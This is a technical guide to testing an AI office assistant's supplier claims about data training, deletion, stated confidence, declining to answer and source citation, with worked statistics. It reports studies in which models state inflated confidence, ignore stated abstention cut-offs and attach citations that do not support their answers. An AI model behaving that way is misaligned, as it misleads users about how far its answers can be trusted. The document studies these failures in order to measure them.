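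If the tester chose the planted passage at random from 100 candidates and the supplier did not train on the conversation, that passage has a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. If it does rank first, either the supplier trained on it or a 1% coincidence occurred. The choice has to be random because a model may prefer the most natural-sounding passage even if it was never trained on it. With ten planted passages, each compared with its own 99 unplanted controls, the chance that at least one ranks first by luck is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, so the tester has to decide beforehand how many first places would count as evidence of training.

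Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used 3,000 planted passages and 3,000 controls to audit a model they had trained on a public collection of company emails. They subtracted each passage's score under the model before this training, to correct for passages to which any model would assign a high probability. The most detectable planted passages were odd but somewhat language-like. Completely random strings of tokens were mostly harder for the model to learn.

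Mitchell and colleagues also tested a promise that a supplier might well make, which is to share or train on only synthetic text generated by a model, not customers' own words. They had their model write 100,000 synthetic emails and trained a second model on them. They could still detect many of the original canaries in the second model, though the signal was much weaker than in the first. In their main tests, each canary appeared ten times and the canaries made up 6.4% of the training data, conditions that a developer can arrange but a customer cannot.

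### Canaries for training by reward

Ordinary canaries work poorly when a supplier trains by reinforcement learning on ratings of the model's answers, because this training changes how a model tends to respond more than which texts it can reproduce. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) therefore proposes testing for a learned behaviour. The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker and, when the marker is present, gives better ratings to answers that include an odd pattern, such as a string of capital letters. If the supplier trains on the documents together with the ratings, the new model should become slightly more likely to produce the pattern when it reads the marker.

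Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models on a question-answering task, half with the documents included and half without. The canaries made up 1% of the data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the models trained without the documents, the method correctly identified 67% of those trained with them, with an interval from 33% to 77%. On a second task, summarising meetings, it identified 60%. With canaries made of random text, it identified 10% at the same false-positive rate, which is no better than guessing.

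A 10% false-positive rate is high for a method used to accuse suppliers. If one supplier in ten trained on documents in breach of its own terms, the method would correctly flag 6.7% of all suppliers and wrongly flag 9%, so most of the flagged suppliers would be innocent. A positive result is a good reason to request an inspection, but it is weak evidence for a public accusation.

The method also rests on several assumptions:

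- The auditor can see the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which some providers do not reveal.
- The canaries survive whatever filtering the supplier does before training.
- The auditor can supply about 1% of the data. Chen and colleagues point to published training sets of about 31,000 and 144,000 examples, for which 1% means 310 or 1,440 conversations. At 0.1% the signal almost disappeared, so a single customer of a supplier with millions of rated conversations would have little hope.
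- The auditor knows how innocent models score. Chen and colleagues set their threshold from 50 models that they had trained without the documents, and no customer has 50 innocent versions of a supplier's model. Markers that the auditor never planted could perhaps serve as controls instead.

The claim tested is also narrower than "we do not train on your data". The compliant models in this experiment were still trained on users' questions, the answers and the ratings. If an answer quotes the customer's contract, a supplier could train on that quotation and still count as compliant.

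### Differential privacy

A supplier might admit that it trains on conversations but claim that no one person's data can change the model much. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on that change, makes the claim exact. Let *M* be the training procedure, *D* and *D*′ two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and *S* any set of models that training might produce. The procedure meets the limit if

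P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and smaller values mean more privacy. At ε = 0, the person's data make no difference. A second parameter, δ (delta), is a small allowance for failure. Developers usually meet such a limit by capping how much each example can change the model in a training step and then adding random noise.

An audit can refute a stated limit. Take a test that guesses whether a given canary was in the training data, and let *S* be the models for which it answers "yes". The probability on the left is then the test's true-positive rate, TPR, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate, FPR. Rearranging gives

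ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

Suppose the test detects 30% of the planted canaries and wrongly flags 1% of the controls. If we ignore δ and sampling error, ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. A supplier that had promised ε = 1 would be wrong, because at ε = 1 a test with a 1% false-positive rate can detect at most about 2.7% of canaries.

Sampling error weakens the bound. If the rates came from 300 of 1,000 canaries and 10 of 1,000 controls, a cautious auditor would use the lower confidence limit for the canaries (27.2%) and the upper one for the controls (1.8%), which reduces the bound from 3.4 to about 2.7. This treats the canaries as independent, which they are not quite when they all go into the same training run. Repeating the canaries has a larger effect. If the auditor planted each canary ten times and the supplier's limit protects single examples, the 3.4 applies to ten examples together,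 and the bound for one is only about 0.34.

The supplier should also specify whether its limit protects a person or a single conversation. Mitchell and colleagues define theirs for one training example, and an employee who has 200 conversations with the assistant would get much weaker protection from such a limit.

An audit cannot confirm a limit, because a weak test gives a low bound whatever the true value is. Mitchell and colleagues say a clean audit is necessary but often insufficient, and also recommend formal methods. To support the claim, someone must check the proof and then check that the supplier's code does what the proof assumes.

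### Turning a policy into checks

AudAgent, a tool from Zheng and colleagues, compares a running agent's behaviour with a privacy policy. Four language models read the policy and turn it into rules with five parts: the type of data, how the company collects it, the purpose, who receives it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent keeps the items that at least three of the models found. It then watches the traffic between the user's computer, the model and any outside tools, detects personal data such as email addresses, and flags or blocks whatever the rules forbid.

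A rule about email addresses might allow the agent to collect them from the user, use them for the task, send them to a named email service and keep them for 30 days. AudAgent starts timing when an address first appears. If the address appears again on day 31 and the user has not supplied it again, AudAgent reports a violation. If it never appears again, AudAgent reports nothing, even if the supplier keeps the address for ten years, because it has no access to the supplier's storage.

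A clean report from AudAgent may miss violations for two further reasons. On two sets of 100 texts, AudAgent found 75% and 52% of the items of personal data, so it may miss nearly half of what passes through. The vote among models can also discard a correct rule. Only one of the four models identified the rule on temporary chats in the retention section of OpenAI's policy, so a threshold of three votes discards it. Vague terms such as Meta's are a bigger problem, because AudAgent then has no number to check.

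The tool still seems useful for the part of a policy that covers what an agent collects and sends. For the office assistant, the buyer could write the rules from the contract and skip the vote.

### What needs access to the supplier

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that a user can test whether a model reveals their personal information, but cannot verify from outside that the developer never used it for training. Verifying that would require what the paper calls membership access, a service that reports whether a given item is in the training data. No current policy requires such a service. California's law on training data requires only a summary from developers, including whether the data contain personal information. Even a membership service would need checking, which Shen and colleagues note requires access to the training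 data.

An inspector with access to the office assistant's supplier could test all five claims in the table:

- For storage, list every place where a conversation can end up, such as the main database, the search index, error logs and the servers of the company that provides the model. Then look for a planted record in each.
- For retention, read the backup schedule. If the supplier deletes a conversation from its main database after 30 days but keeps each backup for 90, a copy can survive for 120 days.
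- For readers, compare the list of people with permission to open conversations against the log of who did, including contractors.
- For deletion, delete the planted record and search every store again after the deadline. Restoring an old backup on a test machine would show whether deleted records come back with it.
- For training, examine the code that selects training data and the list of datasets behind each model, and check that a planted conversation never gets through.

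An inspection is much stronger evidence of deletion than an assistant's failure to mention past conversations, but it covers only the places on the inspector's list. If an engineer once copied a week of conversations to a laptop to fix a fault, the copy would not appear in any schedule and might not appear in any log. The supplier can therefore defend a claim that it deletes conversations from named systems within 120 days, but not the broader claim "We do not keep your data", which also covers the laptop.

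## Claims about stated confidence and declining to answer

A buyer cannot look inside the supplier's backups but can read every answer the office assistant gives, so "it tells you when it is unsure" is easier to test than a promise about deletion. The statement could mean any of these:

- Stated probabilities match accuracy. Of the answers to which the assistant attaches 90%, about 90% are right. The name for this match is calibration.
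- Confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a reader can tell which answers to check.
- The assistant declines to answer when its confidence is below a stated cut-off. Researchers call this abstention.

An assistant can meet one of these claims and fail the others. If it attached 60% to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one, a reader could separate them perfectly, but the percentages would be far from the actual accuracy of 100% and 0%. If it offered a guess about a lease with a well-calibrated 30% confidence, it would not have declined to answer. The office assistant adds "I may be mistaken" to right and wrong answers about equally often, so the phrase does not help a reader tell them apart.

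### Where the confidence comes from

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes three signals of confidence: probabilities inside the model, numbers the model states, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

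P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × …

Longer answers get lower probabilities, so researchers often take the *T*th root of the probability for an answer of *T* tokens. The result still measures how likely the model is to produce one particular wording. If the assistant is equally likely to write "3 May" or "May 3rd", each gets half the probability, although both give the same date. Many suppliers also do not reveal these probabilities.

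A tester can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any system, but the number depends on how the tester phrases the request. Another method is to show the model its own answer in a fresh conversation, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability the model assigns to "yes". According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities but poorly calibrated stated numbers, or the reverse. Whoever writes a claim therefore has to specify which signal it covers.

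Most users see a system's confidence only in words such as "probably". The word has no fixed value, so a claim about it can't be tested until somebody gives it one. The supplier could publish a scale on which "probably" means 60% to 85%, and a tester could then check whether answers containing the word are right that often. Without a scale, the tester can still compare phrases. Suppose 300 of 400 answers containing "probably" are right, as are 450 of 500 answers with no hedge. Accuracy is then 75% with the word and 90% without it, so the word carries some information. It could still mislead staff who take it to mean 95%, so it would be worth asking a few staff members how they interpret it before setting the scale.

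If the assistant carries out a task instead of answering a question, the claim should also specify when it gives its confidence. An estimate at the start helps a user decide whether to hand over the task, and one at the end helps them decide whether to check the work. Errors also accumulate over a task. If each of ten steps has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole task is right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. An agent that reports 98% for the whole task is then overconfident, even if it is well calibrated on each step. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also recommend measuring calibration throughout a model's reasoning, because a confident early error can spoil everything after it.

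### Calibration error and the Brier score

Let *p* be the confidence stated for an answer, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A system is calibrated if, for every value of *p* that it uses,

P(*y* = 1 | *p*) = *p*

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a system is from this. The tester sorts *N* answers into groups with similar stated confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group *b*, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers *n*_b:

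ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score skips the groups and averages the squared error of each stated probability:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. On the Brier score, a wrong answer stated at 90% confidence scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. If the true chance of being right is *q*, the expected score for stating *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is lowest at *p* = *q*, so overstating or understating confidence raises the expected score.

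The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. If every answer in a group has the same stated confidence *p*_b, and *a*_b is the group's accuracy and *a* the overall accuracy, then

Brier score = Σ (*n*_b/*N*)(*p*_b − *a*_b)² − Σ (*n*_b/*N*)(*a*_b − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The parts, in order, are reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and higher is better because stated confidence then separates answers that are more likely to be correct from those that are less likely. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

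Here are three invented assistants that each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right, so uncertainty is 0.16 for all of them:

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Right answers | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% on all 1,000 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| Varied | 95% on 700, 45% on 300 | 665 and 135 | 0 | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.1075 |
| Inflated | 99% on 700, 70% on 300 | 665 and 135 | 0.103 | 0.0199 | 0.0525 | 0.1274 |

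The flat assistant has a perfect ECE, but its stated confidence doesn't help users find errors, because it states 80% for every answer, including the lease date it got wrong. Someone with time to check 300 of its answers would have to pick them at random and would find about 60 of the 200 errors. With the varied assistant, checking the 300 answers stated at 45% finds 165 errors. The inflated assistant flags the same 300 answers, so its confidence is just as useful for choosing what to check, even though its ECE is the worst of the three. A supplier that reports only ECE could therefore make its product look better by replacing informative confidence with the average.

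A measure called AUROC tests only the separation claim. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The flat assistant scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the other two score about 0.83. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it does not show that the inflated assistant's numbers are too high.

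ECE also does not measure how often a system is wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that is always wrong, and gives every answer 0% confidence, has no calibration error. If its answers were all right instead, the same 0% confidence would produce the largest possible error.

### Testing answers stated at 90%

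Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, and 820 of them are right. A calibrated assistant would get 900 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5. The result is 80 below that average, or about 8.4 standard deviations. If the questions were independent, chance could not plausibly produce a gap this large, so the claim that the assistant is calibrated at 90% confidence is false.

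Suppose the tester has only 20 such answers and 16 are right. The accuracy is 80%, which looks worse than 82%, but a calibrated assistant would get 16 or fewer right about 13% of the time, so the result does not refute calibration. It is also only weak support for calibration, since the exact 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%. To have about a nine-in-ten chance of detecting a true accuracy of 82%, the tester needs roughly 150 answers stated at 90%. If the assistant rarely states 90%, collecting that many may require a much longer test.

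With a very large sample, a test can reject a claim over a trivial difference. If a system gave a million answers with 90% confidence and 89.9% were right, its accuracy would be more than three standard deviations below 90%, though the difference would be too small to matter to users. A better claim is that answers given with 90% confidence are right at least 85% of the time, with the tolerance chosen before the test.

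### How grouping answers can mislead

If an assistant states only a few confidence values, such as 70%, 80% and 90%, the tester can check each one separately. If the values vary continuously, few answers share the same value, so the tester has to group the values into ranges, called bins.

Wide bins can hide error. Suppose half of the answers in the 80% to 100% bin have a stated confidence of 82% and are right 92% of the time, while the other half have a stated confidence of 98% and are right 88% of the time. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 90%, so the bin shows no error. Yet stated confidence is off by ten percentage points in each half, and the higher-confidence answers are less accurate.

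Narrower bins hold fewer answers, which adds noise to the measured ECE. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant gives 1,000 answers with confidence close to 80%. If the tester sorts them into 10 bins of 100, the measured ECE averages about 0.03. With 100 bins of 10, it averages about 0.10, because chance differences in either direction add to the ECE. A supplier could make a competitor's product look worse by using more bins.

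Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, calculates how many bins a test can use. The setting is slightly different because the models predict a whole range of outcomes for a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, rather than the chance that one answer is right. In Kipnis's example, the miscalibration goes up and down in 50 waves, with a total error of 0.127, and the tester has 5,000 samples. With 50 bins, each bin covers exactly one wave, so the error cancels out almost completely. To keep the chances of a false alarm and a missed error to a combined 10%, the tester can use at most 303 bins. This maximum grows with the square of the sample size, so doubling the samples would allow four times as many bins.

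No choice of bins removes the problem entirely. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a finite sample can reveal miscalibration only if accuracy changes smoothly enough as stated confidence changes. Its test groups the predictions at several scales and compares the error at each scale with what a perfectly calibrated model would produce by chance, which avoids treating ordinary noise as miscalibration.

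Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state the related limit that no method can estimate ECE accurately for every possible system, however large the sample. For example, two systems might state only confidence values close to 50%. The first is right half the time at every value. The second is always right at 50.01%, always wrong at 50.02%, and either always right or always wrong at each other value, with no pattern. If no value repeats in the sample, the answers from both look like coin tosses, but the first system is calibrated and the second is as far from calibrated as it could be. On the squared version of ECE that they use, the true values are 0 and 0.25, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.125 for one of the systems.

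This is mostly a warning against assumption-free guarantees, since a real assistant is unlikely to behave so erratically. Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure that needs no bins. They sort the answers by stated confidence, subtract each answer's confidence from its outcome (1 or 0), multiply each difference by its neighbour's, and average the products. If the system is calibrated, positive and negative products cancel out on average. If it is overconfident in some range, the differences there are negative on average, so the products of neighbours are positive on average. On average, the measure never exceeds the squared ECE, and it is close to the squared ECE if accuracy varies smoothly with confidence.

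The disadvantage is less power to detect simple errors. Suppose the 1,000 answers in the earlier test had confidence values close to 90%. With 820 right, the measure would average 0.08², or 0.0064, but Chatterjee and Barber's strictest test would reject calibration only above about 0.013. A simple count of correct answers would detect the same error, because 820 is about eight standard deviations below the expected 900. The buyer should therefore start with counts at the confidence values the assistant uses most, then look for subtler patterns.

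### Measurements of current models

Buyers can rarely look up these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked technical reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They describe the check as illustrative, so they may have missed isolated cases.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, with 50 in each of four categories: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling a particular word from a well-known book, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model gave one of four answers and a probability from 0 to 100, and went through the whole set three times. If a model refused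 or gave an unreadable reply, the researchers scored it as a random guess at 25%.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, mostly because it was badly overconfident about spatial questions and word recall. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

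The random baseline is easy to beat. The flat assistant scores 0.16 even though its stated confidence gives no useful warnings. A better comparison is the score each respondent would have got by stating their own average accuracy every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so its flat score would have been 0.827 × 0.173, or about 0.143, and its actual score was 0.040 better. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time, for a flat score of 0.208, and their actual score was 0.103 better. The volunteer's confidence was therefore much more informative than Gemini's, though their Brier scores were almost equal. The sample includes only one volunteer, but the calculation shows how much accuracy can affect the Brier score, which people use to measure calibration.

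Within the GPT-5 family, the Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was 0.121 at high effort. With only 200 questions, the difference between the last two is probably noise. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models, so a newer model can't be assumed to be better calibrated. The benchmark also contains no questions about an organisation's own files, so even a current version could not settle a claim about the office assistant.

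### When it pays to decline

A student who gets no marks for a blank answer and loses none for a wrong one should answer every question, guessing when unsure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models create the same incentive, and that developers train and select models on those tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Letting a model search files does not remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better whenever the search finds nothing.

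They propose stating a cut-off *t* in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering beats declining when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. So answering is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above the cut-off.

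The penalty is 1 at *t* = 0.5 and 9 at *t* = 0.9. At *t* = 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25 = 3, which the 2026 paper uses, but the 2025 paper prints 2. In a test that copied this error, a model with a 70% chance of being right would gain 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 points on average by answering, although the instruction tells it to decline below 75%. With the correct penalty, it would lose 0.2 points on average.

That paper also shows how scoring on accuracy alone can discourage a useful fix. In its experiment, four models answered 4,326 factual questions twice and declined whenever their two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but right answers fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the same fix raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

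### Whether models follow a stated cut-off

The four models in that experiment were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All of them declined more often as the stated cut-off rose. But without the consistency check, every model scored below zero at cut-offs of 75% and 90%, which is worse than if it had declined every question. A score below zero means that the model's answers were right less often than the cut-off required. For example, when told to answer only if they were more than 90% likely to be right, the models were right on less than 90% of the questions they answered.

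In the main test of *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) used 12 versions of four smaller open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Moon stated a cut-off, as Kalai and colleagues do, and in some conditions added an instruction to reply only with the answer or "I abstain". At a cut-off of 75%, adding this instruction raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With the instruction in place, raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% lowered the average share by 0.8 percentage points.

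The models were responding to the offer of a way to decline, and hardly at all to the number, so a tester who saw only the rise to 91% might wrongly conclude that they were following the rule. Without the extra line, a higher cut-off even reduced the share of declined questions, by 5.5 points. Moon also checked whether models declined questions under a loose cut-off but answered them under a stricter one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for the worst version, though no sensible rule can produce that pattern if the model's estimate of its chance of being right stays the same.

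One explanation is that the models had no good estimate to compare with the cut-off. To test this, Moon told each model the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the cut-off and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. So they mostly failed to apply the cut-off even when they were given the probability.

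Training helped in part, but the result was fragile. Moon trained one model to decline according to the stated cut-off. With the cut-off at 75%, the trained model answered only about 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that share to at least 93%.

These results may not carry over to the strongest models, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested did adjust to the cut-off. Moon's largest models had 32 billion parameters, and they barely responded once they had the "I abstain" option. For any model, testing the cut-off directly seems safer than inferring from how often the model declines that the cut-off works.

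### Reporting errors with the share answered

Like a leakage rate, an error rate means little without the share of questions answered. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper gives both for two OpenAI models on the same factual questions. The last column is the error rate divided by the share answered:

| Model and instruction | Answered | Right | Wrong | Wrong among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
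| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 36.8% | 16.0% | 20.8% | 57% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 97.4% | 20.6% | 76.8% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 98.5% | 21.8% | 76.7% | 78% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 99.6% | 20.2% | 79.3% | 80% |

Without an instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the first comparison came from declining to answer rather than from being less able to answer correctly. Even so, more than half of the answers it gave when it could decline were wrong.

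The share answered can also vary with the set-up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a company post with the same title as the 2025 paper, reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of these questions, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly. If that is the same model as GPT-5-mini, it declined 11 percentage points more often in the later run. A supplier should therefore report the settings along with the result.

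*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of how well models describe people, places and other subjects, found a similar contrast between two small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable descriptions of 38.8% of the subjects, but Llama declined much more often, so it made things up in 30% of cases compared with Gemma's 59%. GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half or more of the questions, which reduces errors but gives the user little information. *KGHaluBench* recommends that a model point to where the user could find the answer when it declines. For the office assistant, that could mean linking to the folder of leases. If the organisation has two leases on the same building, it would be better to ask which one the user means.

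Someone also has to decide what counts as declining. "I'm not certain, but the lease probably ends in May" could count as an answer or an abstention. In Moon's study, a model grader counted 20% of one model's replies as abstentions, while a rule that checked for an explicit phrase in the first sentence counted 1%. The buyer should cover such borderline cases in the definition of the failure event and check the grader on them.

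### Two claims for the office assistant

The supplier could replace "it tells you when it is unsure" with these claims. The thresholds are examples, and useful ones would depend on how much mistakes would harm the organisation.

| Field | Claim about stated confidence | Claim about declining |
|---|---|---|
| System version and settings | Release 4.2, with a percentage on every answer | Release 4.2, set to decline below 75% |
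| Population of use | Factual questions about the organisation's files that staff ask in an ordinary month | The same, including questions that no file answers |
| Assumed attacker | None | None |
| Failure event | The answer disagrees with the current version of the relevant file | The same, or an answer that no file supports |
| Measure | Accuracy of answers stated at 90% or more, and the share of wrong answers stated below 70% | Share of given answers that are wrong, and share of answerable questions that get an answer |
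| Threshold | Accuracy of at least 85%, and at least half of wrong answers, with at most 40% of all answers stated below 70% | At most 10% wrong, and at least 80% answered |
| Confidence level | 95% | 95% |
| Exclusions | Questions of opinion | Questions of opinion |
| Expiry | Twelve months, or any change to the model, search tool or kinds of question | The same, or any change to the cut-off |

The claim about stated confidence needs several thresholds because an assistant could easily meet a single one without its stated confidence being useful. An assistant that was right 90% of the time could state 90% confidence in every answer and meet the accuracy requirement, but it would fail the requirement that half of the wrong answers have low stated confidence. An assistant that stated 60% confidence in every answer would meet that second requirement but exceed the limit on low-confidence answers.

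An assistant would meet the accuracy requirement if at least 266 of 300 answers stated with 90% confidence or more were right. If its true accuracy on such answers was 90%, it would pass about four times in five. Testing the warnings requires wrong answers, so the tester may need to ask many questions if the assistant is usually right. With 20 wrong answers, the assistant would pass if it had stated at least 15 of them with less than 70% confidence.

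To test a claim about declining to answer, 300 answered questions with at most 21 wrong would be enough to rule out an error rate of 10% among the answers given. The tester should also run the same questions with the cut-off set at 50%, 75% and 90%. The share answered should not rise as the cut-off rises, and the assistant should not answer a question at 90% that it declined at 50%.

The supplier could enforce the cut-off in ordinary code that withholds any answer with a stated confidence below 75%, so that following the rule no longer depends on the model. An inspector can then verify that the assistant never shows an answer below the cut-off. But the code doesn't check whether the stated confidence is accurate, so it will let through every answer the assistant gives at 80%, even if only half of them are right.

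### Why calibration may not carry over

Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers. Of these, 800 are about the staff handbook, and 95% of them are right. The other 200 are about contracts, and 70% of them are right. That makes 760 + 140 = 900 right answers, so the assistant is perfectly calibrated at 90% on this mix. The legal department then starts using it, and 80% of the department's questions are about contracts. Accuracy among answers stated at 90% falls to 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70%, or 75%, even though the assistant and its accuracy on each kind of question are unchanged.

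Moon found a real case of this. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, converted the result into a probability using questions with known answers, and had a program give the answer only if the probability exceeded the cut-off. This worked fairly well when the questions with known answers came from the same mix as the test questions. With a cut-off of 50%, the program gave 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With a cut-off of 75%, it gave 17%, of which 82% were right, and with a cut-off of 90%, it gave 4%, of which 89% were right. Moon then fitted the conversion on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. With a cut-off of 75%, fewer than 75% of the answers given were right, so declining every question would have scored better. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the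 conversion was too cautious, which does less harm but withholds some right answers.

A buyer can reduce this risk by reporting accuracy separately for each common type of question, with enough answers of each type to test it. If accuracy is poor on contract questions, the supplier can exclude them from the claim or recalibrate on them. Recalibration needs answers to contract questions, labelled by someone who understands contracts.

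## Claims about source citation

To label answers about contracts, someone has to find the clause behind each one, and the office assistant's links should make that easy. But as the head of finance found, a link that opens may lead to a file that supports only part of the answer. The supplier's statement that the assistant "backs its answers with sources" contains at least six claims. An answer about when a lease ends can meet the earlier claims in this table and still fail the next one:

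| Claim | An answer that fails it |
|---|---|
| The source exists and opens | The link leads to a file that somebody has deleted |
| It is the work described | The link says "signed lease" but opens a building survey |
| It supports the statement | The link opens the signed lease, which gives a different end date |
| Every statement that needs support has it | The end date has a source, but the rent in the next sentence has none |
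| The source is reliable | Everything matches the cited file, but that file is an old draft |
| The system used it | Everything matches the current lease, but the assistant took the date from an email and added the link afterwards |

A program can test whether a link opens. It takes a careful reader to decide whether a clause supports a statement, and someone who knows which version is in force to decide whether a file is reliable. Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the assistant used the file.

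Published tests contain examples of most of these failures. *BizSage* (2026) introduced a research agent of the same name and checked the references in twenty literature surveys from each of several agents. A rival agent, InternAgent-1.5, had invented only five references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, Google's Gemini cited Radio France in answer to a question about Elon Musk. The link opened a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph that contained none of the information. The Radio France programme Gemini named was satire, so even a correct link would have led to an unsuitable source. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) covers a more serious failure of reliability, which checking whether the page matched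 the answer would not have caught.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of how well citations support a system's statements. Citation recall is the share of statements needing support that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

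Suppose a manager asks the office assistant about a lease and gets five statements with six citations:

| Statement | Citations | Fully supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lease ends on 31 March 2029 | Lease | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The rent is £84,000 a year and rises with inflation | Lease (gives only the rent), rent review letter (gives only the rise) | Yes, by the two together | 2 of 2 |
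| The landlord repairs the roof | Lease, building survey (does not mention who repairs it) | Yes, by the lease | 1 of 2 |
| Either side can end the lease with six months' notice | Lease (gives this right only to the tenant) | No | 0 of 1 |
| The building has 40 parking spaces | None | No | None to count |

citation recall = 3/5 = 60%

citation precision = 4/6 = 67%

A supplier could easily raise either measure while lowering the other. If the assistant linked every file in the organisation to every statement, recall would be high and precision very low. If it cited only the lease, and only for the end date, precision would be 100% and recall 20%. Liu and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 63% in the original example. A buyer should still set a threshold for each, because staff have to look for sources themselves when recall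 is low and waste time opening the wrong files when precision is low.

Neither measure tests whether a statement is true. The unsupported claim that the building has 40 parking spaces may well be true, and a fully supported end date is wrong if the landlord has since agreed to a new one.

### Statements, partial support and saved copies

The figures for the lease depend on how the tester divides the answer into statements. Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement. A tester could instead separate the rent from its rise with inflation, and the tenant's right to give notice from the landlord's. The citations support five of the resulting seven statements, so recall rises to 71% although the assistant's answer is the same. Smaller statements are easier to grade and usually fairer, but someone has to decide how small to make them.

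The tester also has to decide which statements need support. Liu and colleagues include every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They leave out statements about the system itself and questions to the user, such as an offer to draft a reply.

Evaluators also have to choose how much text a citation covers. Suppose the last of three sentences has a link to a file that supports all three. Liu and colleagues count a citation only for the sentence it appears in, so recall would be 33%. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) also applies the link to the uncited sentences before it, so all three would pass. This rule is closer to how people read, but it penalises a system that meant the link for the last sentence only.

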